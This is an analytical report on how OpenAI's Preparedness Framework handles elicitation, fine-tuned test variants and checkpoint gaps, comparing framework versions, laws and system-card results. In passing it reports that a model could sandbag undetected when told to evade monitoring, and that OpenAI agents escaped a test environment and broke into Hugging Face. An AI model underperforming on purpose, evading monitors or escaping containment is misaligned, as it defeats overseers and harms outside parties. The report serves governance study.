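# Fine-tuning, elicitation effort and model checkpoints in OpenAI's Preparedness evaluations

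## What it means to test a model at full strength

OpenAI tests its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The first version of the policy dates from 18 December 2023 and the second from 15 April 2025. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a safety report released with the model. These results can understate what a model can do if the testers didn't get the best out of it, or if the model they tested wasn't the one that users later received.

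### How a test result decides a release

A Preparedness evaluation is a test of dangerous capability that OpenAI uses to assign a model a level under its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version of the framework (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

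Every covered model goes through a set of automated tests. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions written by domain experts on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate the model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and call for safeguards, or it can ask for a closer look, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. If the scores stayed below the indicative levels, it can also conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board may reverse.

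OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and limiting access to trusted customers. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it. None of these requirements applies to a model below both thresholds. Weak testing produces low scores, so it can spare the developer the work and expense of meeting them.

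In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticize the policy on other grounds, namely what it obliges OpenAI to do about risk. Whether the test result was right is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on elicitation.

### Ways of getting more out of a model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The same model can score very differently depending on how testers do this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a claim about a model's capability applies only to the testing configuration used unless it comes with an account of the elicitation.

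Plain prompting takes the least effort. Testers give the model the task in ordinary words and grade its answer. Next come tailored prompts, in which an expert writes instructions for the domain and may include worked examples. These also take little effort, but OpenAI thought their effect could be large. The first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), describes a hypothetical scenario in which staff discover a much better prompting technique, update their estimates, and expect the next model to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months.

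Testers can then give the model tools, such as a code interpreter or a debugger, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use those tools, keep notes and work through many steps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an extreme case. On the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. After Project Naptime put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. On other benchmarks, according to the paper, an unchanged model often improves steadily, without such a jump.

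Repeated attempts matter by themselves. Evaluators report them as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) is about 65%. How dangerous this is depends on whether an attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, but a flawed laboratory protocol may look much like a sound one, so pass@k can overstate the danger there.

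None of this helps if the model refuses to answer. Released models go through post-training, the training after the base model is built, which shapes how they follow instructions, reason and refuse. In a capability test, a refusal looks like a failure even though the model may be able to answer. Testers therefore use a pre-mitigation model, a research version without the released model's safety training, or a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests. The two terms overlap in practice.

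Removing refusals makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but it adds no skill, so a helpful-only model is not a worst case. If post-training never gave the model practice at, say, chaining exploits against a hardened browser, the helpful-only version also lacks that practice. It will attempt the task but may do it badly.

In task-specific fine-tuning, testers train the model further to do better in one dangerous domain, typically on examples of the task done well, and then run the evaluation on the result. This is the most laborious method on the list, and OpenAI promised in December 2023 to use it. It can bring out an ability that prompting leaves hidden, and it can also add some new skill. Both count toward a worst-case estimate, because a capable adversary with the weights could do the same fine-tuning.

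Fine-tuning does not replace simpler methods such as scaffolding and repeated attempts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that fine-tuning gives no estimate of what tools and scaffolds would add, or of what a very large training run could teach. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), fine-tuning can also fail because the demonstrations suit the model poorly or the training does not carry over to new tasks. A serious test at full strength would put the fine-tuned model into a good scaffold and let it try repeatedly.

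The elicitation effort expected of a developer usually depends on what an attacker could do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of enhancement, including fine-tuning, but acknowledges that there is no clear boundary because some further improvement is always possible. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly calls for the highest system settings, a model variant that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning where the attacker's access warrants it, for example if OpenAI releases the weights. This is partly reasonable, because a customer who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model. But someone who steals the weights could fine-tune it, and Barnett and Thiergart report an expert view that determined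 states could already steal model weights in 2024.

A list of methods also doesn't show how thoroughly a developer applies them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this criterion for a list that included fine-tuning and multi-agent setups. The missing details included the resources the developer assumed attackers would have and the computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

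### Which version the testers had

Training produces a long series of versions of a model, though the model's name suggests only one. The developer trains a base model on a very large body of data, then post-trains it, saving the weights at intervals. Each saved version is a checkpoint. Two checkpoints from the same base model may differ in how well they reason, write code or use tools, because the later one has had more training or a different mix of training. The release checkpoint is the version that users receive at launch.

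Testers often work on an earlier checkpoint because testing takes time and training continues meanwhile. Automated tests run quickly, but a study with human participants or a round of expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) needs a working model well before launch. Outside testers also need access and time to adapt their own scaffolds. If the developer keeps improving the model during those weeks, the finished report describes an older version.

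OpenAI planned in 2023 to run evaluations before, during and after training, because a dangerous ability could appear long before launch. Early testing becomes a problem if a developer relies on the results for the release without repeating the important tests. A model can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the figures published at their launch.

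The checkpoint gap is how much more capable the release checkpoint is than the checkpoint tested. It should usually be positive, since developers train further to improve the model. In a given domain, it can be zero or negative if the last stretch of training focused on something unrelated or reduced the model's capability in that domain.

### The two gaps together

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. Adding both gaps to the test result gives the quantity that a release decision ought to rest on:

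capability that matters = measured score + elicitation gap + checkpoint gap

The elicitation gap and the checkpoint gap add up exactly to the total gap if testers measure them in order. The elicitation gap is the rise in score when testers improve their methods but keep their original checkpoint. The checkpoint gap is the further rise when they keep the better methods and switch to the release checkpoint. The order matters because methods and checkpoints can interact. Extra training in tool use may add nothing under plain prompting but a great deal inside a scaffold, so a developer who compares two checkpoints with weak elicitation may find no difference and wrongly report that the checkpoint gap is negligible.

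Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on a hacking test and treats 60 as the threshold for High. Two months before launch, testers run a helpful-only checkpoint with a simple scaffold and measure 45, which is 15 points below the threshold. Fine-tuning on hacking tasks would have added 10 points, and the final two months of training add another 8. With that fine-tuning, the released model would score 63, which is over the threshold, but the developer has shipped it without the safeguards that a High model requires.

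In this example, fixing only one shortfall would not have been enough, because the model would still have passed. It would have scored 55 if the testers had fine-tuned the old checkpoint, and 53 if they had retested the release checkpoint with the simple scaffold, assuming the extra training helps equally under either method.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The example shows a mismatch between what a test can prove and what a release decision needs. If a model breaks into a hardened system, the test establishes a lower bound on its capability, which better elicitation cannot reduce. To release a model on the ground that it is below a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound, or evidence that the model can do at most a certain amount. A failed test does not provide one, because the failure may have come from the prompt, the scaffold or the checkpoint.

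In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, and commits to accounting for this uncertainty in its assessments. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot produce an upper bound at all, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers instructed it to evade monitoring, but this is not evidence that it does so unprompted.

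To learn what human attackers could extract from a model, however, a developer only needs to be better at elicitation than they are, which is less demanding than finding the model's true ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this is possible in principle, and they list models without safety training and access to fine-tuning among the advantages evaluators may have. Gaining an advantage over attackers seems to me the best reason for testers to fine-tune a model even when ordinary users cannot.

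 Without it, they have to assume that no attacker will find a better prompt or scaffold than theirs.

The two kinds of bound also explain why the gaps matter for some findings and hardly at all for others. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and paused activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI based that decision on the upper bound, before it had proof that the model was Critical. By 1 September it had proof from expert-led tests, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026), in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, having delayed parts of its development and release, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber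 capabilities. Better elicitation could only have confirmed that finding, but it could overturn a finding that a model is below a threshold.

One remedy is to leave a margin by setting the alarm lower. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends conservative thresholds to guard against poor elicitation, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, has outlined research to inform a "safety margin" for later enhancements. In the invented example, an 18-point margin would lower the alarm from 60 to 42, so the measured 45 would set it off. But to choose that margin, the developer needs some idea of how large the two gaps are, which requires someone to have done the fine-tuning and tested the later checkpoint at least once.

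## What OpenAI committed to in writing

In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to run its dangerous-capability tests on models it had fine-tuned for misuse. The April 2025 version replaced that promise with a much narrower one. Neither version explicitly requires OpenAI to test the exact checkpoint it releases, though both have wording that comes close.

### The promise to test fine-tuned models

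Version 1 mentions fine-tuning twice. The first mention is part of the explanation for why OpenAI tracks each area of risk separately. One reason is that fine-tuning "or other domain-specific enhancements" may bring out more of a model's ability in a given area, so OpenAI committed to including tests of "these enhanced models". By itself this promise is weak, because a team could keep it without any fine-tuning. The enhancements also include tailored prompts and "language model programs", roughly what testers now call scaffolding.

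OpenAI makes the stronger promise in the passage on pre-mitigation risk, the risk that a model poses before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI wants its understanding of that risk to take account of a "worst known case" model "specifically tailored" to the domain. It says staff will run the evaluations on base models, with strong prompts where these help, and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. A misuse vector is a way of using the model to cause harm, such as breaking into hardened servers.

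OpenAI's wording, "we will be running", reads as a commitment. It presented the fine-tuned tests as an addition to prompting, so a good prompt can't replace them. Neither can testing a helpful-only model, because its extra training only teaches it to stop refusing. Version 1 tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act and sustain itself without human direction), so the promise, read literally, implies at least four specially trained variants for each full round of testing.

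However, Version 1 sets no minimum for training data, computing power or staff time, so a brief training run on poor examples would have met the wording while adding almost nothing to the test. The word "known" also limits the promise to techniques that OpenAI was aware of. No developer can use a technique that nobody has found, but a developer that does little to look for techniques will find this standard easier to meet.

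Version 1 also contains an instruction to use the "best known capability elicitation techniques" for both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk scores. It is unclear whether this counts as a commitment, because it appears at the top of a sample scorecard that OpenAI labelled as illustrative. The label seems to apply mainly to the invented results below it, and the instruction is consistent with the body of the document, so it probably describes what OpenAI meant to do. But OpenAI's invented results include scaffolding and tools but no fine-tuned model. In the body, OpenAI is also more cautious about the post-mitigation score, writing only of "attempting to verify and test" the worst known case.

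Elsewhere in version 1, OpenAI moves between promises and aims, sometimes on the same subject. Its safety baselines prohibit deploying any model whose risk after mitigations is above medium, but in the passage on scoring, OpenAI is only "aiming to keep" the risk at that level. In a February 2025 update on voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) presented the parallel limit on further development as a rule, about two months before it replaced version 1.

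In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed version 1 but called it very vague in several places and thought it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. That fits the fine-tuning promise fairly well, because OpenAI was clear that it would do the tests but didn't specify how well it would do them.

### How often OpenAI had to test

Version 1 commits OpenAI to testing before, during and after training, and often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change", so OpenAI can't test fine-tuned variants once and rely on the result for years. It adds that this "would include" any increase of more than 2x in effective compute and any major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.

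The compute figure could be a minimum, which would require OpenAI to test after every doubling of effective compute and also whenever a model's abilities change noticeably for another reason. It could also be the working definition of a non-trivial change, in which case OpenAI wouldn't have to test again until effective compute had doubled or somebody had made a breakthrough.

The difference is large for late checkpoints. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of effective compute by the time its testers receive a checkpoint, and uses another 5 on post-training before launch. The increase is 1.05x, far below the trigger, but if those 5 units went into practice at hacking, the model might have become much better at it. The developer would then have to test again if the compute figure is a minimum, but not if it is the definition.

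The wording favours reading the commitment as a minimum, since "would include" normally introduces examples of a wider duty. OpenAI's later account of its progress also supports this reading. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, the company explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that counted only compute would miss improvements made without such runs.

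The wider duty is difficult to enforce, though, because OpenAI decides what counts as non-trivial and may not learn that a model has changed until it has run the test. An outside auditor with access to the training records could check fairly easily whether compute had doubled, but would find it much harder to check whether OpenAI should have noticed a change in capability.

### Whether version 1 covered the release checkpoint

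Version 1 does not explicitly oblige OpenAI to test the release checkpoint. It mentions checkpoints once, as an example of what staff will evaluate periodically during training. The promise to test "after training" is more useful, but post-training makes it unclear when training ends, and a developer could regard a model as finished while still adjusting it.

The best argument comes from the deployment rule. Version 1 permits OpenAI to deploy only a model whose risk after mitigations is medium or lower, so the deployed model must have a score. If two checkpoints differ materially, a score for the earlier one isn't a score for the model that users receive. OpenAI could answer that "model" in this rule means the whole product, with all its checkpoints. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to catch non-trivial changes, which would have little purpose if a score carried over from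 one checkpoint to the next however much the model had changed.

One of the hypothetical scenarios at the end of version 1 supports the stricter view. In it, a model reaches high risk in persuasion, and staff keep testing it with and without mitigations. The result "holds true through the rest of the development process", and an outside audit confirms it before OpenAI approves the release. The scenario isn't binding, but it shows that OpenAI envisioned testing up to launch.

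Version 1 probably required OpenAI to test either the release checkpoint or one so close to it that the remaining training made no real difference. On that reading, OpenAI could rely on a near-final checkpoint if it had good grounds for thinking its later changes were trivial, but not if it had seen clear gains since the test.

Audits might have settled these doubts. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the method. An auditor trying to reproduce a worst-case result would have needed the fine-tuned variant, and so would have found out if OpenAI hadn't made one. OpenAI committed firmly to holding audits but left their timing to the Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and the board. It also added a proviso in its scenarios, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

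### What version 2 requires instead

In Version 2, which covers elicitation more fully, OpenAI writes that its evaluations "are intended to approximate" what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract from the deployment candidate model". A threat model is a description of who might cause harm and how. This changes the standard from the worst case that OpenAI knows how to produce to the most that a particular kind of attacker could get. The wording is also weaker, because "are intended to" describes a purpose rather than promising an action, as "we will be running" did.

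The passage requires top system settings, a model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds. For a reasoning model, top settings would naturally include the longest available thinking time. These requirements are stricter or more exact than anything in version 1, which mentioned scaffolding only as one example of a possible enhancement.

Version 2 mentions fine-tuning in a parenthesis at the end, as an example of how the measures "should be tailored depending on the level of expected access". The example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI has therefore dropped its general promise to fine-tune. Version 2 doesn't call for a variant trained in hacking or biology if OpenAI offers the model only through its own services and customers cannot retrain it.

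Version 2 requires fine-tuning when OpenAI releases weights, but this is an example of a broader principle about the access an attacker is expected to have. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while keeping the weights to themselves. The principle should apply there too, because an attacker with that access can also retrain the model. Version 2 lists "enabling finetuning" next to releasing weights among the changes that can make an existing assessment out of date. The passage doesn't mention theft, and a thief's access isn't expected in the ordinary sense.

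The phrase "deployment candidate" is the nearest version 2 comes to a rule on the release checkpoint. It ties the estimate to the version that OpenAI proposes to release, which is clearer than anything in version 1. A candidate can still change between the test and the launch, however, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens then. Two other passages suggest that it would often not repeat the tests:

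- Version 2 covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only when they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".
- A footnote adds that a model which OpenAI fine-tunes from one already found to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

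Both passages have the same weakness as the duty in version 1 to catch non-trivial changes, because somebody has to measure the new version to find out whether it has improved. They are sensible for minor product updates, since repeating every study after each one would be wasteful. But a modest gain could change the result for a model that scored just below a threshold, so the passages are less reassuring there.

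The framework no longer includes the compute trigger or the commitment to test before, during and after training. Instead, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model in development could pose a severe risk before release, it will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to bring under the framework. OpenAI will now work with third parties on an independent evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

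OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on models with safeguards in place, which it now called a "flawed approach", and began assessing each safeguard separately. It had a good reason for this, because a model that refuses in a test may comply after a clever prompt. But the change makes the test without safeguards more important, because its result now determines whether OpenAI needs strong safeguards.

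OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage policies and misuse monitoring, which removed any duty to test a model fine-tuned for persuasion. The blogger thezvi rejected OpenAI's reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and pointed to the old Critical threshold, under which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Fortune (2025) highlighted a different relaxation, that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

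Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations, as ailabwatch observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, but it reserves the right to summarize or redact.

### Adler's objection and OpenAI's reasons

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had quietly reduced a safety commitment by dropping the tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad to see the framework updated. He also claimed that OpenAI had not run the tests it promised in version 1, which is a claim about its practice rather than the framework's wording.

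The texts support his claim that OpenAI reduced its commitment. In version 1, OpenAI promised fine-tuned variants for every tracked area, while in version 2, fine-tuning depends on the attacker's access. Version 2 also covers scaffolds, settings and refusals, which version 1 treated loosely or left out. These additions arguably make the new passage better overall, but they don't explain why OpenAI had to remove the old requirement.

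He was also right that OpenAI did it quietly. In a twelve-item change log appended to version 2, OpenAI describes the revision on elicitation as providing "more detail" and "making clear that we will consider a range of techniques". A reader who hadn't compared the two versions would take this for an expansion. OpenAI lists other cuts in the log, including safety drills, the low and medium risk levels, and the tracking of persuasion, but not the loss of general fine-tuning, the compute trigger or the firm promise of audits. The announcement of version 2 doesn't mention those three losses either.

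OpenAI gave four reasons for the rewrite. It expected stronger models to need safeguards that take more planning, and it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also wanted to share its current thinking in a fast-moving field, and it had learned from a year of experience. The pace of releases comes closest to explaining the change on fine-tuning, because automated tests can run on every new model, whereas building a specialist variant for each area takes time and skilled staff. But OpenAI kept slower expert-led studies as a check on the automated scores, so it could have kept fine-tuning among them, perhaps for one model in each generation.

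The first reason also depends on an assumption about elicitation. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. Supporting that conclusion requires an upper bound on what the models could do. If the earlier tests left out the promised fine-tuning, the evidence was weaker than OpenAI's wording suggests.

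### Legal duties since 2026

Until recently, OpenAI could rewrite these promises whenever it liked. Two sets of rules now apply alongside them, and OpenAI addresses both in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document is the company's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is also the public summary of the fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

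The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a lower threshold than in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is less detailed on elicitation. OpenAI repeats that any one-time effort gives a lower bound on capability, and promises "appropriate safety margins" without quantifying them. The framework does not require OpenAI to test fine-tuned variants or the release checkpoint.

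OpenAI also states that some evaluations can help rule out a new level of capability, but this is true only if the elicitation was good enough. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This practice partly makes up for the missing detail. For persuasion, which has returned as "harmful manipulation", OpenAI expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release rather than tests beforehand.

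The EU Code sets a higher standard than OpenAI's public summary of its response to the Code. It calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model, and lists fine-tuning as one possible technique. Testers must at least match what the relevant misusers could do. Like version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, this ties the effort to an attacker, so the Code doesn't restore the unconditional promise of 2023. OpenAI's full safety framework may contain more on fine-tuning than the summary.

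For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also undertakes to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. One of its examples is a model whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training". Every six months, it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it won't consider an update necessary if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. These duties would apply if a later checkpoint differed greatly from the one in an existing report, but they don't specify which checkpoint the original report should describe.

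California's act prescribes no method of elicitation, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty once it is in that framework. OpenAI chose its governance framework to meet this requirement. The duty therefore applies most clearly to that document, which makes no promise about fine-tuned variants. The elicitation passage is in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI places practices that may go beyond the law. Failing to follow version 2 would not obviously breach the act, although a regulator might argue otherwise because OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices.

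A lawsuit may test whether OpenAI's broader safety promises have legal force. In November 2026 California sued the company over an incident that July, in which its AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, and that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive.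 The suit concerns containing and monitoring models, so a victory for the state might settle little about elicitation, though it could make companies more careful about what they promise in public.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

A month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023. OpenAI said the incident was not the only reason it was tightening its safety practices more widely. It also planned tougher safeguards when scaling up post-training, the stage where a gap between checkpoints can open.

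The measures that OpenAI announced at the same time have little to do with elicitation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers the security of research environments, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and alignment research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. These steps reduce the danger from a capable model under development, but they don't make measurements of its capability more accurate.

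In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November 2026. When it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, it still linked to version 2, so the elicitation rules in that version still applied to its most dangerous model so far.

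Outside scrutiny has advanced faster than the framework's written commitments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor could then compare a tested checkpoint with the one OpenAI released, a check that version 1's audit clause didn't spell out. But the assignments ITPro describes cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and don't include repeating the Preparedness capability tests.

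| Text | Fine-tuned variants | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 1 (2023) | Required for each misuse vector, without mitigations | Tests before, during and after training, and after any non-trivial capability change; no explicit rule on the release checkpoint |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (2025) | Depends on the attacker's expected access, for example if OpenAI releases the weights | Estimate must concern the "deployment candidate"; no explicit rule on retesting if the candidate changes |
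| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | No specific requirement | Reassessment if further post-training undermines the basis for accepting the risk, for models under the EU's AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | One possible technique within a duty of state-of-the-art elicitation | Reflected in the reassessment duty above |
| California's frontier AI act | Left to the developer's published framework, which the developer must follow | Left to the developer's published framework, which the developer must follow |

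## What the system cards disclose about fine-tuning and checkpoints

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to run tests on fine-tuned models, and any results would be expected to appear in its system cards. Three cards that it issued while version 1 of the Preparedness Framework was in force contain only one set of results from a model labelled as fine-tuned. That model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already released, rather than one of the new models that the cards assessed. OpenAI disclosed more about checkpoints, and by January 2025 it was listing which tests had used an earlier version of the model.

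All three cards cover reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published the card for o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the card for the full o1 on 5 December 2024, and the card for o3-mini on 31 January 2025.

| Card | Version that took the Preparedness evaluations | Pre-mitigation model tested | Result from a fine-tuned variant of the new model | Stated difference from the release |
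|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Near-final o1-preview; not stated for o1-mini | Yes, for both | None | "Slight" gains in the final o1-preview, with figures for some tests |
| o1 | Near-final o1 | Yes | None | Not stated, beyond a warning that scores in production may vary |
| o3-mini | Launched model, except for two human persuasion tests and one coding run | Yes | None | Small post-training improvements, without a comparison of scores |

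### GPT-4o and the "final sweep"

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published five weeks before the o1-preview card, describes evaluations throughout training and a final sweep before launch. The model can evidently still change after a final sweep, because OpenAI used almost the same words about o1-preview and then added that the version it had tested was near-final. The GPT-4o results may therefore come from a version earlier than the one released.

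OpenAI was more specific about GPT-4o's external red teaming, which is separate from the Preparedness evaluations. More than 100 outside testers took part between March and late June 2024. In the first phase, 10 people tested early checkpoints, and in the second, 30 tested versions with early safeguards. In the third, 65 tested later checkpoints and release candidates, and in the fourth, 65 tested final candidates through the iPhone app.

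For some voice-safety tests, OpenAI also published scores for both an early version of GPT-4o and the deployed one. For example, when asked to identify a speaker by voice, the early version correctly refused 83% of the time and the deployed version 98%. These tests measure good behaviour rather than dangerous ability, but they show that OpenAI could already run the same test on two checkpoints and publish both scores.

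### What the last stretch of training added to o1-preview

OpenAI did so for capability in the o1-preview card, at least on a few tests. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real software bugs. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the model must retrieve hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI gave the models 12 attempts at each challenge. ProtocolQA has 108 questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

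| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview | Pre-mitigation o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 28.4% | 41.4% | 38.4% |
| Capture the flag, high school | 26.7% | 43.0% | About the same as final |
| Capture the flag, collegiate | 0% | 0% | About the same as final |
| Capture the flag, professional | 2.5% | 7.3% | About the same as final |
| ProtocolQA | 73.1% | 81% | 74.5% |

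OpenAI introduced these differences as "slight further improvements" but called them a "nontrivial uplift" in its notes on the individual tests. The second description is more accurate, since the 13-point difference on SWE-bench is about 62 more bugs fixed out of 477, and the score on professional hacking challenges almost tripled.

By testing the pre-mitigation model, which had no safety training, OpenAI had already measured most of the improvement from the near-final version to the final model in software and hacking, but little of it in laboratory troubleshooting. On SWE-bench, the near-final version scored 10 points below the pre-mitigation model, and the final model scored 3 points above it. In hacking, the final model only matched the pre-mitigation model. On ProtocolQA, the near-final version scored just 1.4 points below the pre-mitigation model, and the final model scored 6.5 points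 above it.

OpenAI stated that the SWE-bench gain did not change the model's Low classification for autonomy. The hacking result plausibly didn't change the model's classification either, since the pre-mitigation model had done about equally well and OpenAI doesn't use the high-school challenges in its risk evaluations.

In the December card, published 12 weeks after o1-preview's launch, OpenAI replaced the model's persuasion results from a near-final checkpoint with results from the deployed one. It also gave new hacking scores for o1-preview of 50% on high-school challenges, 25% on collegiate ones and 16% on professional ones. OpenAI attributed the change from the September card to an updated method and said the results differed "slightly", although the collegiate score had risen from zero. The new method may have elicited more of the model's ability or used easier challenges, and OpenAI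 doesn't separate the two effects in the card.

### Models without safety training

OpenAI used pre-mitigation models in all three cards, and it described the o3-mini one as also helpful-only. The benefit is clear from MakeMePay, a game in which the model plays a con artist and tries to persuade GPT-4o to hand over money. o1-mini obtained a payment in 14.8% of conversations without safety training and 0.7% with it. OpenAI attributed such differences mainly to refusals. Testing only the safety-trained version would have missed nearly all of that ability.

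On other tests, the safety-trained version did better. The safety-trained o1-preview scored at the 82nd percentile of human responses for persuasive writing, compared with the 76th for the pre-mitigation model. In a test of laboratory automation, the safety-trained o1-preview fetched a published genome file from a public database every time, while the pre-mitigation model always failed. On a harder, open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the launched o3-mini scored 23% and the pre-mitigation model 18%.

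Refusals probably don't explain these failures, because the pre-mitigation models had no safety training that would make them refuse. The two versions had different post-training, and the released one apparently learned some things that the research version did not. So a pre-mitigation score isn't a reliable upper estimate even of what a model can do with prompting and scaffolding alone, and it makes sense to use whichever version scores higher. OpenAI did this in its chart of o1-preview's performance on autonomous computer tasks, though it gave ease of visualization as the reason.

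### The row for fine-tuned GPT-4o

The only result labelled as fine-tuned comes from the same laboratory automation test. OpenAI gave models a computer interface and asked them to do jobs a human lab assistant might do. It reported results on three tasks: using AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures; fetching the genome file; and ordering DNA from the supplier Twist. Some models ran in OpenAI's scaffolds and others in a web browser scaffold built by Ranger, a software-testing company.

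| Model | AlphaFold | Genome file | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% |
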